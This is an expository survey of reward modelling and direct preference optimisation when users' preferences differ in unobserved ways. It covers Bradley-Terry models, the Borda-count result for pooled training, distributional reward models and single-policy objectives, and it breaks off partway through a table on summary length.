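# Reward modelling and preference optimisation for users whose preferences differ in unobserved ways

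## Learning from comparisons, and what a single reward does with disagreement

Reward modelling and preference optimisation train a language model on people's choices between its responses. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, and training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of response that people picked. The usual procedure treats all the choices as evidence about one scale of quality that everyone shares. But people want different things from a response, such as a short summary or a long one, and the dataset normally records their choices without recording these preferences.

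A growing number of methods replace the reward scale shared by all users with a separate reward for each user. That reward depends on an unobserved variable, which the developer infers from a few of the user's choices and uses to adapt what the model writes. All of these methods start from the standard way of learning a reward from comparisons.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison, or preference pair, is a record that a user preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$, usually a neural network, that gives higher scores to responses it predicts users will prefer.

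Getting from scores to choices takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a reward gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The higher-reward response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. Conversely, if a response wins with frequency $p$, the model assigns the pair a reward gap equal to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

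*Logic-Logit* (2026), a paper on choice modelling, gives the usual explanation for why choices are random here even though the reward is fixed. The chooser's utility for each option is a fixed part plus a random disturbance drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. With two options, this gives the formula above.

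Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

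### From a reward to a policy, and the DPO shortcut

The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

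The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and a policy with no penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

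This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, put both terms under the same average and factor out $-\beta$:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but dividing it by its own sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is

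$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula shifts the reference model's probability towards high-reward responses, and the shift is stronger when $\beta$ is smaller. Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

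$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy itself. With $s_\pi(x,y)$ as shorthand for $\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, it is

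$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here $s_\pi$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. It is the policy's implicit reward, meaning the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Using it in place of a reward model loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that in every set of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has this form. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at its best setting.

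### Letting the reward depend on the user

By default, both RLHF and DPO use pooled training, which fits one reward model or policy to all users' comparisons without recording who made them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a social-choice assumption when annotators differ, because the fit determines whose preferences count. DPO doesn't avoid the problem, since it changes how the reward is parameterised but still fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons.

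The repair is a latent factor $z$, an unobserved variable that makes users' rewards differ. It may be a discrete type, as in the user types of Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, or a continuous vector, as in the framework of Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. Either way, each user still follows the Bradley-Terry model, but with a personal reward:

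$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1;z) - r(x,y_2;z)\big)$$

Anyone looking at the pooled data sees the average of this over the population:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1;z) - r(x,y_2;z)\big)\Big]$$

The average sits outside the logistic function, and that placement causes most of the trouble.

Suppose two equally large groups of users compare responses A and B. The reward gap between A and B is +2 for the first group and −2 for the second. A and B are a conflicting pair, meaning that users of different types would rank them in opposite orders. Each group picks its favourite 88% of the time, so both have a clear preference. Across the two groups, A wins $\frac{1}{2}(0.88 + 0.12) = 50\%$ of the comparisons. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the best single reward gives A and B the same score. Under DPO, the comparisons favouring A and those favouring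 B cancel out, and training leaves the relative probability of the two responses where the reference model had it. A policy trained for the first group alone, starting from a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, would choose A over B 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found the same result in a simulation. Two types of user agreed about one half of a numerical scale and disagreed about the other, and the pooled reward was flat over the disputed half.

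A flat reward at least fits the pooled data, in which A wins half the time. Often no single reward fits the pooled data. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c. Type 1 users give them rewards of 4, 2 and 0. Type 2 users, the other half of the population, are indifferent and choose at random.

| Pair | Type 1 picks the first | Type 2 picks the first | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
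| a against b | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| b against c | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| a against c | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

In a single Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their rewards, and these differences add. If the log-odds are 0.80 for a over b and 0.80 for b over c, they must be 1.60 for a over c. In the pooled data, they are only 1.05, because the logistic function is nearly flat at the top. Type 1 users were already close to certain, so doubling their reward gap raises their choice rate by only ten percentage points and the pooled rate by five.

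Shirali and colleagues prove the general point with a cycle. Under any single Bradley-Terry model, the product of the probabilities for "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" must equal the product for the same cycle run the other way. In the example the products are about 0.123 and 0.071, so no single Bradley-Terry model fits. Their illustration uses two types of user, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, who rank the options identically. A single reward can therefore fail even when people agree on the order of every option and differ only in how strongly they prefer some to others.

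More data won't fix this. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best single reward spaces the three responses 0.63 apart, so it predicts 65% for a against b where the truth is 69%, and 78% for a against c where the truth is 74%. If the dataset happens to contain no comparisons of a with c, the spacing becomes 0.80 and the prediction for that pair rises to 83%. Not one user has changed their mind, and yet the reward depends on which pairs the developer chose to show. Nor is either spacing the average of the users' rewards, which would be 1. (What pooled training recovers, given enough data, is an ordering by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats the alternatives shown against it.)

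### Noise within a person and difference between people

The 50% in the first example would also appear in the pooled data if every user were indifferent between A and B. The variation would then be noise within each person, who might choose differently on another day, rather than disagreement between people who would each choose the same way again. A developer should respond to the two cases in opposite ways, because indifferent users lose nothing when A and B get equal rewards, while divided users lose a good deal.

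Real data have this ambiguity too. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries with those of the standard algorithm, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. Agreement between different people can't show whether every judge picks the better summary with probability 77%, or whether 77% of judges always favour one summary and 23% always favour the other, because we would expect 65% agreement in either case. These calculations treat all pairs as alike, which they surely were not.

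Repeated choices by the same person can. In the divided population, a user who makes two independent choices between A and B makes the same one 79% of the time, from $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$. In the indifferent population the figure is 50%. To use this, the likelihood has to hold $z$ fixed across all of one user's choices:

$$P(\text{all choices of one user}) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_j \sigma\big(r(x_j, y_{w,j}; z) - r(x_j, y_{l,j}; z)\big)\right]$$

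Pooled training in effect averages over users separately for each comparison and then multiplies the results, as if a new user made each choice. The methods that follow therefore need data that link comparisons to users, even if only by an anonymous ID. How much linking they need depends on identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single value for the quantity being estimated.

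Difference between people also comes in more than one form. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, separate the direction of a preference from its strength. Two annotators may both favour the response about fairness over the one about efficiency, one of them firmly and the other barely. Their method replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$, which governs how sharply choices respond to a reward gap, with a random one:

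$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' log ratios of policy to reference probability, and training learns the distribution $p(\beta)$ along with the policy. If strength doesn't vary, the distribution can shrink to a point, which gives ordinary DPO. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate alignment performance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. But $\beta$ is always positive, so changing its value never changes which response is preferred. With the two groups at +2 and −2, MixDPO would still rate A and B equally. It also draws $\beta$ afresh for each comparison, so it carries over no information about the user. It handles the second worked example better than the first.

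### The same problem in economics

Economists arrived at the same kind of model decades earlier, while predicting which car or which way of travelling to work people would choose. Their standard tool, the logit model, extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options. In 1980 two pairs of researchers (Boyd and Mellman, and Cardell and Dunbar) introduced a version in which the weights people put on an option's attributes vary randomly across the population. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, write it as a logit probability averaged over a distribution of tastes, which is the population formula above with $z$ as the taste. When the distribution has finitely many points, economists call the result a latent class model, and its classes are the user types in the alignment papers.

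McFadden and Train proved that under mild conditions such a mixture can approximate arbitrarily closely the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a utility with random parts. Assuming that each individual follows Bradley-Terry therefore restricts the model little, provided that individuals may differ. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show which distribution of tastes to use or how complicated to make it, though in simulation studies they cite, a few classes often captured quite complex patterns. They also note that the data may not be enough to identify the distribution. The problem is harder with language models, because an economist can list the attributes of a car, while the attributes of a response that matter to users have to be learned too.

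### Three things to do about it

One goal is to measure the disagreement. A model can estimate a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, which distinguishes a response everyone finds mediocre from one that half the users love and half dislike. A developer can then see where a pooled reward hides a conflict but, as Kobalczyk and colleagues point out, cannot tell from the distribution what any particular user wants.

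Another option is to serve everyone with one policy that takes their disagreement into account. Shirali and colleagues argue that this is necessary when a deployed system can't observe a user's type, and may be preferable even when it can, for instance where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety should outweigh individual taste. The developer must then decide how to weigh users against each other. Using the standard loss is also a choice of weighting, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this loss often skews the model towards the majority.

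The most ambitious goal is to adapt to each user. The system receives a context set, the few comparisons from one user that serve to infer that user's latent factor, and predicts the user's next choice by averaging over the values of $z$ that remain plausible:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \text{context}) = \int P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid z)\; p(z \mid \text{context})\, dz$$

In the first worked example, a few comparisons are enough to infer a user's group, provided they are on further pairs where the two groups also have reward gaps of +2 and −2. With no context, the best prediction of a user's choice is right 50% of the time. After one comparison, the user is 88% likely to belong to the group it points to, and the chance of predicting the next choice correctly rises to 79%. A second comparison pointing the same way raises that chance to 87%, close to the ceiling of 88% set by the noise in the user's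 own choices. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two groups, their sizes and their rewards are known, and a real method has to learn all of that from the same comparisons. They also depend on which pairs are in the context set. If both groups had the same reward gap on every pair in it, the prediction on a conflicting pair would stay at 50% however many comparisons the user supplied.

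## Distributional preference learning and the voting rule implicit in pooled training

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when users disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, pooled training combines their preferences using a voting method called Borda count. The paper also proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one, so that developers can find the responses people disagree about.

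### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of it. People may use information that the model isn't given, such as the day of the week. Developers may merge comparisons made by different criteria, as when some annotators pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Annotators may want different things, in which case the hidden context is who made the comparison. And a single person may judge erratically, in which case the hidden context is the error in each judgment.

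The term is therefore broader than a user's latent factor, which stays fixed across all of that user's choices. Let $u(y,z)$ be the utility of response $y$ in context $z$, meaning how much the chooser values it. "Reward" refers only to the score that training produces. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the chooser always takes the response with the higher utility and splits ties evenly, so all the randomness comes from $z$. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the share of comparisons in which $y$ beats $y'$, with the prompt omitted from the notation.

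### The Borda count theorem

With $n$ possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of a response is

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y')$$

The Borda count of a response $y$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response picked at random, where a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as a half. According to the theorem, pooled Bradley-Terry training gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count.

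Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which works out as

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

The left side is the average win rate of $y$ in the data, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with $r(y)$, so ordering responses by reward gives the same order as Borda count. In the earlier example with three responses, the best single reward got both of a's win rates wrong, but their predicted average, 71.5%, matches the true one.

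The proof makes no use of why people's choices vary, so it covers noise and disagreement alike. It does assume that developers draw pairs uniformly at random, collect unlimited comparisons and let the reward model score every response independently of the others. Statisticians had the mathematics long before language models existed: Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. (DPO fits the same likelihood and inherits the ranking.)

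### A small group with a large need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using its customers' comparisons of responses. Some responses describe the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but 80% of the customers have high incomes. Suppose the high-income customers get a utility of 1 from other content and 0 from the aid information, while the other 20% get 10 from the aid information and 0 from other content.

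The aid information has an average utility of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, compared with $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for the other content. Yet the other content wins 80% of comparisons, so its pooled reward is higher by 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. A policy that started by giving the two responses equal probability would end up offering the aid information 20% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and about once in a million responses with $\beta = 0.1$. If every customer instead chose noisily, following the Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, the other content would still win 58% of comparisons, and the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would offer the aid information about 3% of the time.

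The Borda count of a response equals its average percentile rank among all possible responses, averaged across people. If a student who can't afford college without a grant and one who is mildly curious about grants both rank information about financial aid first, their preferences count the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. Average utility gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, and they note that catering to them could be quite dangerous.

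### When the two rules agree

Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking if the noise that hidden context adds to each response's average utility is independent across responses and follows the same distribution for all of them (with a mild condition on its shape). The college example doesn't meet this condition, since utilities range from 2 below the response's own average to 8 above it for the aid information, but only from 0.8 below to 0.2 above for the other content.

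It isn't enough for the majority to side with average utility on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Everyone who gets a utility of only 1 from b gets 0 from a. So a beats both b and c 60% of the time, while b beats c 90% of the time. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, but b still ranks first under pooled training because it beats c so often.

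Even a better algorithm could not always recover average utility from the same data. Suppose response d has utility 0 for everyone, while response e has utility 3 for half the population and −1 for the other half. In a second population, e has utility 1 for half the people and −3 for the rest. Each response wins half the comparisons in both populations, but e's average utility is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

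### The incentive to misreport

Voters can gain under Borda count by misstating their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can too. Suppose five annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Three prefer short to medium to long, and the other two prefer medium to long to short. If everyone is honest, the medium answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the long one, an average of 70%. The short answer averages 60%, so the medium answer ranks first.

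Now suppose two of the three who like short answers choose the long answer over the medium one, though they prefer the medium. The medium answer's average falls to 50% and the short answer comes first. Misreporting doesn't hurt them, because the long answer was never going to win. This argument is theoretical, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not look for the behaviour in real annotators. An annotator would need to know roughly how others choose, and alone would have little influence in a large dataset. Such misreporting matters more for organised groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one remedy, the Median-of-MLEs, which learns from noisy comparisons while leaving labellers little to gain by manipulating them.

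### What later work has said about the Borda result

Researchers have since examined what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail, as they do in practice. One concern is that the ranking can depend on which responses developers choose to compare. If we add two paraphrases of b to the table above, and everyone values them exactly as they value b, the Borda count of a becomes 0.58 and that of b 0.56, so a now comes first although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a likely problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many similar alternatives, but the developer has to choose how to measure similarity.

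Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that when rewards are linear in fixed features of the response, training can rank one response below another that every annotator likes less. Training fits all comparisons at once, so it may misorder a unanimous pair to better fit others that carry more weight in the loss. Borda count always ranks the unanimously preferred response higher. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss that restores this guarantee.

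Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers usually collect only one label for each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so the Borda count reduces to the number of rivals a response has beaten. This is another voting method, the Copeland rule, and it always ranks a response that beats all its rivals first. Xiao and colleagues offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice, and they recommend taking a majority vote wherever a pair has several labels. A majority vote would rank response a first in the table. In the college example it would make things worse, because it would remove the preferences of the 20% who need the aid information from the data. Where a pair has only one label, that label is one person's opinion, so in the table the label for a against b would favour b 40% of the time.

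How much average utility pooled training can lose is a further question. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. (In the college example with noiseless choices, always giving the other content yields a ratio of 2.5.) They let each user follow a personal Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor $\eta$ that sets how sharply choices respond to them. With no KL penalty, they prove that

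$$\text{distortion of Borda count} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}\right)^2$$

If users choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 5.5. No method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee better than about 2.3, the value of the expression inside the brackets.

Distortion can be worse when training has to keep the policy near a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$. In these cases, the reward model is most accurate on the pairs that appear most often in the data, but the reference policy confines the choice to responses that annotators rarely compared with each other. If developers choose the two members of each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney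 and colleagues, 2026), which Haghtalab also co-authored, reports milder results. RLHF comes close to the best achievable average utility when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF, and otherwise the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The worst cases therefore depend heavily on how developers pick the pairs, though even a near-optimal average can leave a minority badly served.

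### A distribution in place of a score

Distributional preference learning keeps the same data and changes what the reward model outputs. In the mean-variance form, the network gives each response a mean $m(y)$ and a variance $v(y)$, and treats the response's utility as a draw from the normal distribution with those parameters. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with a mean equal to the difference of the means and a variance equal to the sum of the variances. The probability that the first draw is higher is therefore

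$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{m(y_1) - m(y_2)}{\sqrt{v(y_1) + v(y_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded choices. With a gap of 1 between the means, the better response wins 84% of the time if the variances sum to 1, and 63% if they sum to 9. A response that sometimes loses to poor rivals and sometimes beats excellent ones thus acquires a large variance.

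In the categorical form, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values between 0 and 1. The probability that $y_1$ wins is the total probability of all pairs of values in which $y_1$ has the higher one, plus half the probability of a tie. If half the users love a response and half dislike it, this form can represent their utilities as two separate peaks, which a normal distribution can't.

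Either form yields a measure of how much hidden context matters across a dataset:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(y)] + \mathbb{E}[v(y)]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean score across responses, and the denominator adds to this the average variance within a response. A value of 1 means that the response explains all the variation in utility, and $1 - R^2$ is the share due to hidden context. More data would not remove that share, because it measures inconsistency in the choices rather than uncertainty in the model's estimates.

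However, inconsistent comparisons can also come from noise, and the method can't separate noise from disagreement because it doesn't record who made each comparison. It also draws the two responses' utilities independently, although the same person judges both. Given the exact distributions from the college example, it predicts that the aid information will win 28% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions the method recovers the true distribution of utilities.

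### Tests on synthetic and relabelled data

Their synthetic test used responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a response equals its number $a$. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is $2a$ in half of all contexts and 0 in the other half, so the average is still $a$. Average utility therefore rises steadily along the whole scale, but the Borda count is $a + 0.1$ below 0.8 and half that above, so it drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the boundary. The response at 1 has the highest average utility but the same Borda count as the response at 0.45. A standard reward model followed the Borda count closely. The distributional models correctly gave high variance to the responses above 0.8.

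The larger test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Merging the two parts makes the criterion hidden context. But the original prompts revealed the criterion, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators had agreed with each other.

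They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and used them to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The risk-averse versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is $m(y) - 2.33\sqrt{v(y)}$ in the mean-variance form.

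| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

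The distributional models detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the mean-variance form, $R^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Risk-averse scoring then used the variance by comparing responses at the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt can have the higher mean because it is often more helpful, but it also has higher variance because the two criteria conflict over it. The 1st percentile can therefore favour the safe response.

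The standard model trained on combined data preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs. With risk-averse scoring, the categorical model did so in 25 pairs and the mean-variance model in 38, and both were about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. Without risk-averse scoring, the distributional models did worse than the standard one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how the reward models score existing responses and did not train a chatbot with them.

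Risk aversion suits this case because the low end of the distribution represents real harm. It works much less well when users have different needs. In the college example, the aid information has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the other content has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The risk-averse scores are then −7.3 and −0.1, so the method would reject the aid information more firmly than pooled training does.

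Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the high-variance responses before deploying a model, and in the college example this might well help them notice that some students need aid. But the chatbot still couldn't tell which students those are. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so even a comparison the student has already made can't change how it scores answers to that student.

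## Direct preference optimisation with one policy for a mixed population

A chatbot that can't tell its users apart has to serve them all with one policy, so its developer must decide what that policy should maximise. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should maximise the average of the users' rewards. They show that DPO maximises something else, and work out what a developer would need to know about the annotators to make DPO maximise the average instead.

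### The average reward and its rivals

Suppose users fall into types, and a user of type $z$ gives response $y$ a reward of $r(y;z)$, where the notation omits the prompt. To train a single policy, the developer needs a rule for combining these rewards into one. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an additive constant, so Shirali and colleagues require a rule that ranks responses the same way whatever constant we add to each type's rewards.

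Maximising the reward of the worst-off type fails this test. If type A gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and type B gives them 0 and 1, the lowest rewards are 0 and 1, so this rule picks the second response. Adding 10 to both of type B's rewards changes nobody's choices, but the lowest rewards become 3 and 1, so the rule now picks the first. The average rewards go from 1.5 and 1 to 6.5 and 6, so the first response has the higher average in both cases.

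Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only affine rules pass, meaning weighted sums of the types' rewards plus a constant. Strictly, an increasing function of such a sum, like its cube, also passes, but it ranks responses identically. The proof does not determine the weights. If every user counts equally, the result is the average reward $\bar r(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[r(y;z)]$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, defend the same target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk. They concede that Harsanyi's utilities are defined over gambles and theirs over definite outcomes.

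There is still a case for targets other than average reward, because a high average can hide a small group that does very badly. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer can make the worst-off rule workable by fixing a common zero, such as by measuring every type's reward relative to the same default response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead minimises the largest regret of any type. Regret is how far a type falls short of the best it could have had, so the constants cancel. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a policy that reflects opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In the college example, where 20% of customers need information about financial aid, a proportional chatbot would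 offer it about 20% of the time, while one that maximised average reward with a weak KL penalty would offer it almost always.

The average also uses a questionable unit, because in the Bradley-Terry model the size of a person's rewards reflects how consistently they choose. An annotator who clicks carelessly will seem to care less than a careful one, and will count for less in the average.

### Where the DPO derivation breaks

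Let $\Delta_z = r(y_1;z) - r(y_2;z)$ be type $z$'s reward gap between two responses, and let $h_\pi = s_\pi(y_1) - s_\pi(y_2)$ be the gap between their implicit rewards under policy $\pi$. If we put the average reward into the RLHF objective, the solution has the same form as before, with $\bar r$ in place of $r$. The best policy $\pi^*$ therefore satisfies

$$h_{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_z[\Delta_z]$$

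So far nothing has gone wrong. The trouble comes at the next step, when DPO uses $\sigma(h_\pi)$ as the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$. In a mixed population that probability is $\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(\Delta_z)]$, so DPO finds $\pi^*$ only to the extent that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\Delta_z)\big] \approx \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\Delta_z]\big)$$

If half the users have a gap of +4 and the other half a gap of −2, the average gap is 1, and its sigmoid is 73%. The average of the users' preference probabilities is only 55%. DPO fits the 55%, which gives a gap of about 0.2.

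A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues implies that DPO ranks responses by Borda count instead of average reward. When developers sample responses unevenly, a response's Borda count is its win rate against alternatives drawn from the developer's sampling distribution. Its average reward doesn't depend on that distribution.

### Two examples and a survey

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the dependence with two equally common types and three responses:

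| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response $y_2$ has the highest average and beats $y_1$ in 50.2% of comparisons. But $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5% of the time, while $y_2$ beats $y_3$ only 52.0% of the time, so comparisons with $y_3$ raise $y_1$ relative to $y_2$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data, DPO ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ once the share of $y_3$ passes 3.7%. Raising that share from 2% to 4% is therefore enough to change DPO's top response from $y_2$ to $y_1$.

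The flip could go unnoticed in a real dataset, which could show either order by chance, because the two Borda counts differ by only 0.1 percentage points at 2%. The bias is clearer when all three responses are equally common, because $y_1$ then leads by 1.7 points and no amount of data will put $y_2$ first. Oddly, noisier annotators would help here, because DPO would prefer $y_2$ again if every gap had half its effect on people's choices.

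The other example concerns the length of a summary, with three equally common types:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.502 |
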